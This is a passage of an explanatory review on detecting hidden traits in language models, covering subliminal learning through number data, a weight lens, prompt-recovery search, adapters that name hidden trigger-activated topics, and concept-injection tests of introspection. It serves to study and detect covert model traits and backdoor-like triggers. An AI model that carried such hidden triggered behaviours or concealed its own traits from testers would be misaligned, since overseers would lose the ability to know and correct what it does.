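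None of the three readings fits the essay competition well. The models' answers about outcomes were consistent, and their writing improved when they were asked for more effort. Perhaps the models ranked the outcomes correctly and nothing interfered with their writing, but the ranking has no influence on how well they write. The same could be true of the favourites that student models acquire from number lists.

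## Measurements and interventions inside the model

A student model's stated favourite and its choices are both outputs, so a tester who relies on them will miss any trait the chosen prompts don't bring out. Someone with access to the model's weights can look for the trait there instead. They can also change the model's activations and test whether the model detects the change.

### Reading a trait from the weights

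Amjith and colleagues call their method the weight lens. A LoRA student differs from the original model only by its weight updates, Δ*W*. If training made owls more prominent in the student, these updates should push its activations along the original model's direction for "owl".

To find that direction, the researchers run the original model on four phrases ending in the word, such as "This is a cat", and average the activations at the last token. They subtract the average for the other candidate words and scale the result to length 1. They then take the updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. Each layer has two such matrices, and the lens uses nine layers. The score of a word *w* is

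$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top}\, \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

where τ̂ is the word's direction and *m* runs over the matrices. For an input *x*, the update adds Δ*W*ₘ*x* to the stream, and τ̂ᵀΔ*W*ₘ*x* is the part of that addition along the word's direction. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, with a variance of 1, the average square of this part would be exactly the term in the sum. The word with the highest score is the lens's guess.

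Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, with "owl" at (1, 0), "frog" at (0, 1) and "hawk" at (0.8, 0.6), and training produced two updates:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction for "owl" selects the top rows, whose squared lengths are 0.25 and 0.04, so "owl" scores their sum, 0.29. The direction for "frog" selects the bottom rows and scores 0.03. "Hawk" scores 0.25, nearly as much as "owl", because its direction is close to the one for "owl".

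Reversing the sign of every number in both matrices would leave the scores unchanged, but the updates would then push away from "owl" wherever they had pushed towards it. A high score therefore means that training changed something related to the word, not that it made the word more likely. For example, the recipe models that Agarwal trained to leave out garlic might well score highly for "garlic".

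Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on 30 students whose teachers had a preference for one of three animals or three colours. The lens ranked the name of the preferred animal or colour first among 12,688 English words for 24 students, and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a related word came first, with "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The correct colour came first for 14 of the 15 colour students, even though the image generator had rarely shown their colours.

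They also compared the lens with the students' answers, using the same 30 animal or colour names for both. The lens ranked the trait first for 25 students. When they instead ranked the names by how much their log-probability in the answers had risen during training, the trait came first for only 5 students, because related names, such as "hawk" for eagle students, often rose more. Comparing each student with students that had other traits raised this to 17, the best result from the answers.

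### Is there a trait to find?

Ranking words by score always puts some word first, even for a student with no trait, so Amjith and colleagues trained ten neutral students on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt. For each student, they measured how many standard deviations each word's score was above its average for the neutral students, and took the largest value as the student's detection score. With the English words, all 54 students with a trait had higher detection scores than any of the ten neutral students.

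The separation is excellent, but the neutral students had the same training recipe as the others and differed only in their teacher. Someone testing a commercial model rarely has ten neutral copies to compare it with. They would also need the model's weights from before fine-tuning to calculate the updates and find the word directions. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once, so an owl preference might be harder to detect than in a student whose data carried little else.

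The lens also showed signs of the teacher's attitude. For 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the highest-ranked words were negative, such as "coward" and "stressful", and the trait itself had a median rank of 1,033. When the researchers used all 36 layers and gave each matrix equal weight, "disgusting" came first for all 19, but for none of the neutral students or the 30 students in the main test.

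To find the hated thing, they removed the direction of the top word from all the other words, ranked them again, and repeated this for 20 words. The trait came up for 10 of the 19 students. In another test, they ranked phrases such as "love owl" and "hate owl". For 18 of the 19, the "hate" phrase for the right trait ranked above the "love" phrase.

So training on numbers had passed on some of the teacher's attitude, even for cats, though the students' answers about loved animals barely reflected it. It is less clear whether the students had learned to hate cats in particular. The teacher's prompt included an instruction to fill its answers with hatred, which could have made the students more negative in general. An update that strengthened disgust and owls separately could also give "hate owl" a high score.

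### Searching for the teacher's prompt

A developer who has the training data can look for a hidden trait before training a student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this by searching for the system prompt that best predicts the data.

The method relies on the fact that a prompted teacher is just the original model with a prompt *s*\* in front of its input. If *p*ₛ is the original model's distribution over replies under some other prompt *s*, its average loss on the teacher's replies is

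$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p_{s^*})\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\Vert\, p_s)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's replies, which doesn't depend on *s*. The second measures how far the two distributions differ, and it is never negative and is zero when *s* is the teacher's own prompt. With unlimited data, therefore, no prompt can predict the numbers better than the teacher's own, which includes "You love cats".

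Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues begin with a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replaces the system prompt's words and that gradient descent can adjust freely. They then tell the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences. They use these replies only as candidates, building the text one sentence at a time and keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of the training data.

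The researchers ran the search five times per teacher on data from four Qwen teachers that had each been prompted to favor a particular animal. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the animal. Seven standard methods of searching for text never found a prompt that named it, and an earlier method that also uses soft prompts found one in 7 runs. With the recovered prompts, the original model named the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teachers' own prompts and 4% with no prompt.

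Two Llama students barely changed after standard training on their teachers' numbers, yet the prompts the search recovered from those numbers usually described the right animal preference. The search can therefore show that data carry a trait, but not that a student trained on the data has it. Such data still aren't necessarily harmless, because Llama students acquired the preference when Hu and colleagues either added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing, or trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors.

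The search was less reliable when a steering vector, not a prompt, had given the teacher its preference. In about a third of these runs, the candidates included a prompt naming the animal, but the search selected another that fitted the data better. A short text may be unable to describe every effect of a change to the activations. Recovered prompts can also contain invented details, such as an unrelated remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattering the user. Hu and colleagues studied only data deliberately constructed to carry a trait, so it remains unclear how well the search would work on a messy real dataset.

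### Training a model to describe a weight difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe weight changes in words. They used the same setup as the introspection adapter.

Researchers made 4,760 copies of a model, each trained to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only after a particular code. They trained an adapter on all but 100 copies, then applied it to those 100 and asked "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a language-model judge gave the answers an average of 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, guesses based on answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter therefore revealed a trait that the copies did not express in ordinary conversation.

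The topic adapter worked only for changes like those in its training. On models fine-tuned on news stories, where the right answer was the underlying headline, it scored 1.25. An adapter trained on such models scored 4.22 on them, but only 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code, and it found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that working back from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour, just as recovering a scrambled password is harder than scrambling it.

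| Method | What the tester needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lens | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and a list of candidate words | Can't tell promotion from suppression; often ranks a hated concept low |
| Text optimisation | The training data, and a model whose weights are open | Names traits that the student didn't acquire; less reliable with steered teachers |
| Learned descriptions | Weights, and thousands of copies with known changes | Hardly transfers to other kinds of change; can't name triggers |

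None of these methods works if the tester can reach the model only through a chat window. A developer, who has both the weights and the data, could combine the methods. If the search turned up owls but the lens showed nothing unusual about the word, then most likely the data carried the preference and the student failed to learn it.

### Adding a concept and asking what the model notices

Concept injection tests self-reports by giving the model an internal state that the experimenter already knows. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. He added the vector to its activations in some trials and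 added nothing in others.

If Lindsey had asked what the model was thinking about, the vector could simply have made it say "bread", much as a tendency to name owls makes a model answer "owl". Lindsey instead asked about injected thoughts, and the concept of bread gives the model no obvious reason to answer "yes" to that question. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

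Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice anything. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, so a correct report is good evidence of an injection. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that there was no injection, because most injections went unreported. Sometimes an unreported concept still affected the reply. With the vector for "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

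A vector might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions that the model normally answers no to, and the vectors didn't make it say yes more often. The warning about injected thoughts seems to matter more. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers referred to the injected concept. Anthropic published *Signs of introspection in large language models* in October 2025, so these figures don't cover more recent Claude models.

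*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the experiment on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using 500 concepts. The table shows how often three versions of the model reported an injection, whether or not they named the concept. The second and third rows are for a fairly weak injection.

| Version of Gemma 3 | Reports when there was an injection | Reports when there was none |
|---|---|---|
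| Before chat training | about 40% | 42% |
| Released chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version said yes equally often whether or not a concept had been injected, so its answers carried no information. The released model was cautious about saying yes but was never wrong when it did. Removing its tendency to refuse made it report far more injections, which suggests that training it to deny having thoughts had suppressed some accurate reports. It both reported the injection and named the right concept in 4.6% of injection trials before this change and 24.1% after.

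To find the cause, the researchers used a tool that splits a layer's computation into many small components, called features. Some late features promote the answer "no" by default. Many earlier features respond to unusual activations and suppress these late ones, which allows a "yes". With a stronger injection, the chat model detected the injection in 39.5% of cases. Resetting 200 of the late features to their normal activity, while leaving the injection in place, cut this to 10.1%. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Yes", it still named the concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%.

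Noticing a change and naming it therefore depend on largely separate processes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion with other open models. These models could often tell that something was wrong but not what it was, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This makes such a model's statement that something has changed more trustworthy than its description of the change.

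The possible bias towards "yes" is still a concern for some models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a researcher named Godet found that injections made a Mistral model more likely to agree that 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found that models could detect injections better than chance in a task with no yes-or-no answer, so this bias doesn't fully explain how models detect injections.

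### Noticing a change and knowing a habit

An injected thought about bread lasts for one reply, while an owl trait is present in every conversation. In the injection experiments, the model normally runs without the vector, and chat training has adjusted its default answer of "no" to suit that condition. Fine-tuning changes what is normal for the model, so a student model whose activations are always shifted slightly towards owls has no unshifted activations to compare them with.

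A subliminal student may be well suited to this test. Fine-tuning on numbers adds much the same vector to its activations at every token, as an injection does, so the network might treat the shift towards owls as foreign. A tester could find out by asking such students whether they detect an injected thought. The shift may be too weak to detect, though. Amjith and colleagues found that students move only 26% as far as their teacher does in the direction set by the system prompt, and models usually miss weak injections.

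Another result from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that a model can report temporary changes well but fail to report a permanent one. The researchers trained a constant vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised its rate of detecting injected concepts by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training. When nothing else was injected, Gemma always answered no, although the vector was altering its activations the whole time. The training had rewarded that answer, so this result illustrates the possibility but is not a fair test of it.

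Even a student that correctly noticed owls in its activations would be describing only its current state. To say "I tend to write about owls", it would also have to work out what it does in other conversations, which the injection experiments don't test. A habit that depends on a trigger is even harder to report, because little of it may be active when the tester asks. Goel and colleagues' adapter could report hidden topics without the code, so the network must have contained some trace of them. The models made almost no use of that trace in their own answers, which scored 1.21 out of 5.

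### Information that is present but unused

A direction can carry information that a researcher can decode but the model doesn't act on. This is an objection to every method of reading a trait from a model's internals.

The weight lens can go wrong in this way. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second number of every input that reaches the layer is zero. An update with (0, 0.5) in its top row and zeros below gives "owl" a score of 0.25, yet it never adds anything to the activations. Such an extreme case is unlikely after training, because gradient descent adjusts the update in response to inputs in the training data. But those inputs were lists of numbers, and the update may have a much smaller effect when the prompt is about something else.

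In several experiments, information could be decoded from a model but did not have the expected effect. The lens could decode colours from students whose colours didn't appear in pictures. "Disgusting" ranked first for all three students of the cat-hating teacher, though two of them almost never named cats when asked what they hated. In Gemma, resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted the word "yes" made no meaningful difference to its reports, although those features had looked like an obvious cause. The probes in Agarwal's ingredient study may likewise have detected the kind of dish rather than a learned constraint.

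Whether the model uses a direction can depend on the task. The colour students, for example, used what they had learned when they named a favourite.

Researchers can answer the objection by changing the direction and observing the behaviour. Amjith and colleagues did this with the average shift in each animal student's activations, and measured the students' tendency to see their own animal in unclear pictures. Subtracting the shift where the model processed the picture removed 40% of that tendency (95% interval 32 to 51), while subtracting a random vector of the same length removed 10%. Adding the shift to the original model produced 56% of the tendency (38 to 86). The students therefore use this shift, but it doesn't account for the whole effect.

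The shift is not the same as the word direction that the lens reads, however. The part of it along the trait's word accounts for only about a third of its push towards pictures of the trait. To test the lens's own reading, an experimenter could remove the owl part from each update:

$$\Delta W'_m = (I - \hat\tau\,\hat\tau^{\top})\,\Delta W_m$$

Removing the direction for "owl" from a copy of the student sets the lens's score for that word to zero. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so the model could still name an owl in a photograph. If the student stopped favouring owls in its answers and pictures, the trait would depend on something the lens had detected. If the preference remained, the lens might have detected only a by-product of the trait. The experimenter should also remove the direction for an unrelated word from another copy, to check that this doesn't have the same effect.

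If an intervention did not change the behaviour, the result would be harder to interpret, because a network can spread the same information over many components. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, resetting the highest-ranked early features that respond to unusual activations reduced detection only modestly. But the early features had a large effect as a group, since resetting all the ones linked to one of the late "no" features roughly doubled that feature's activity.
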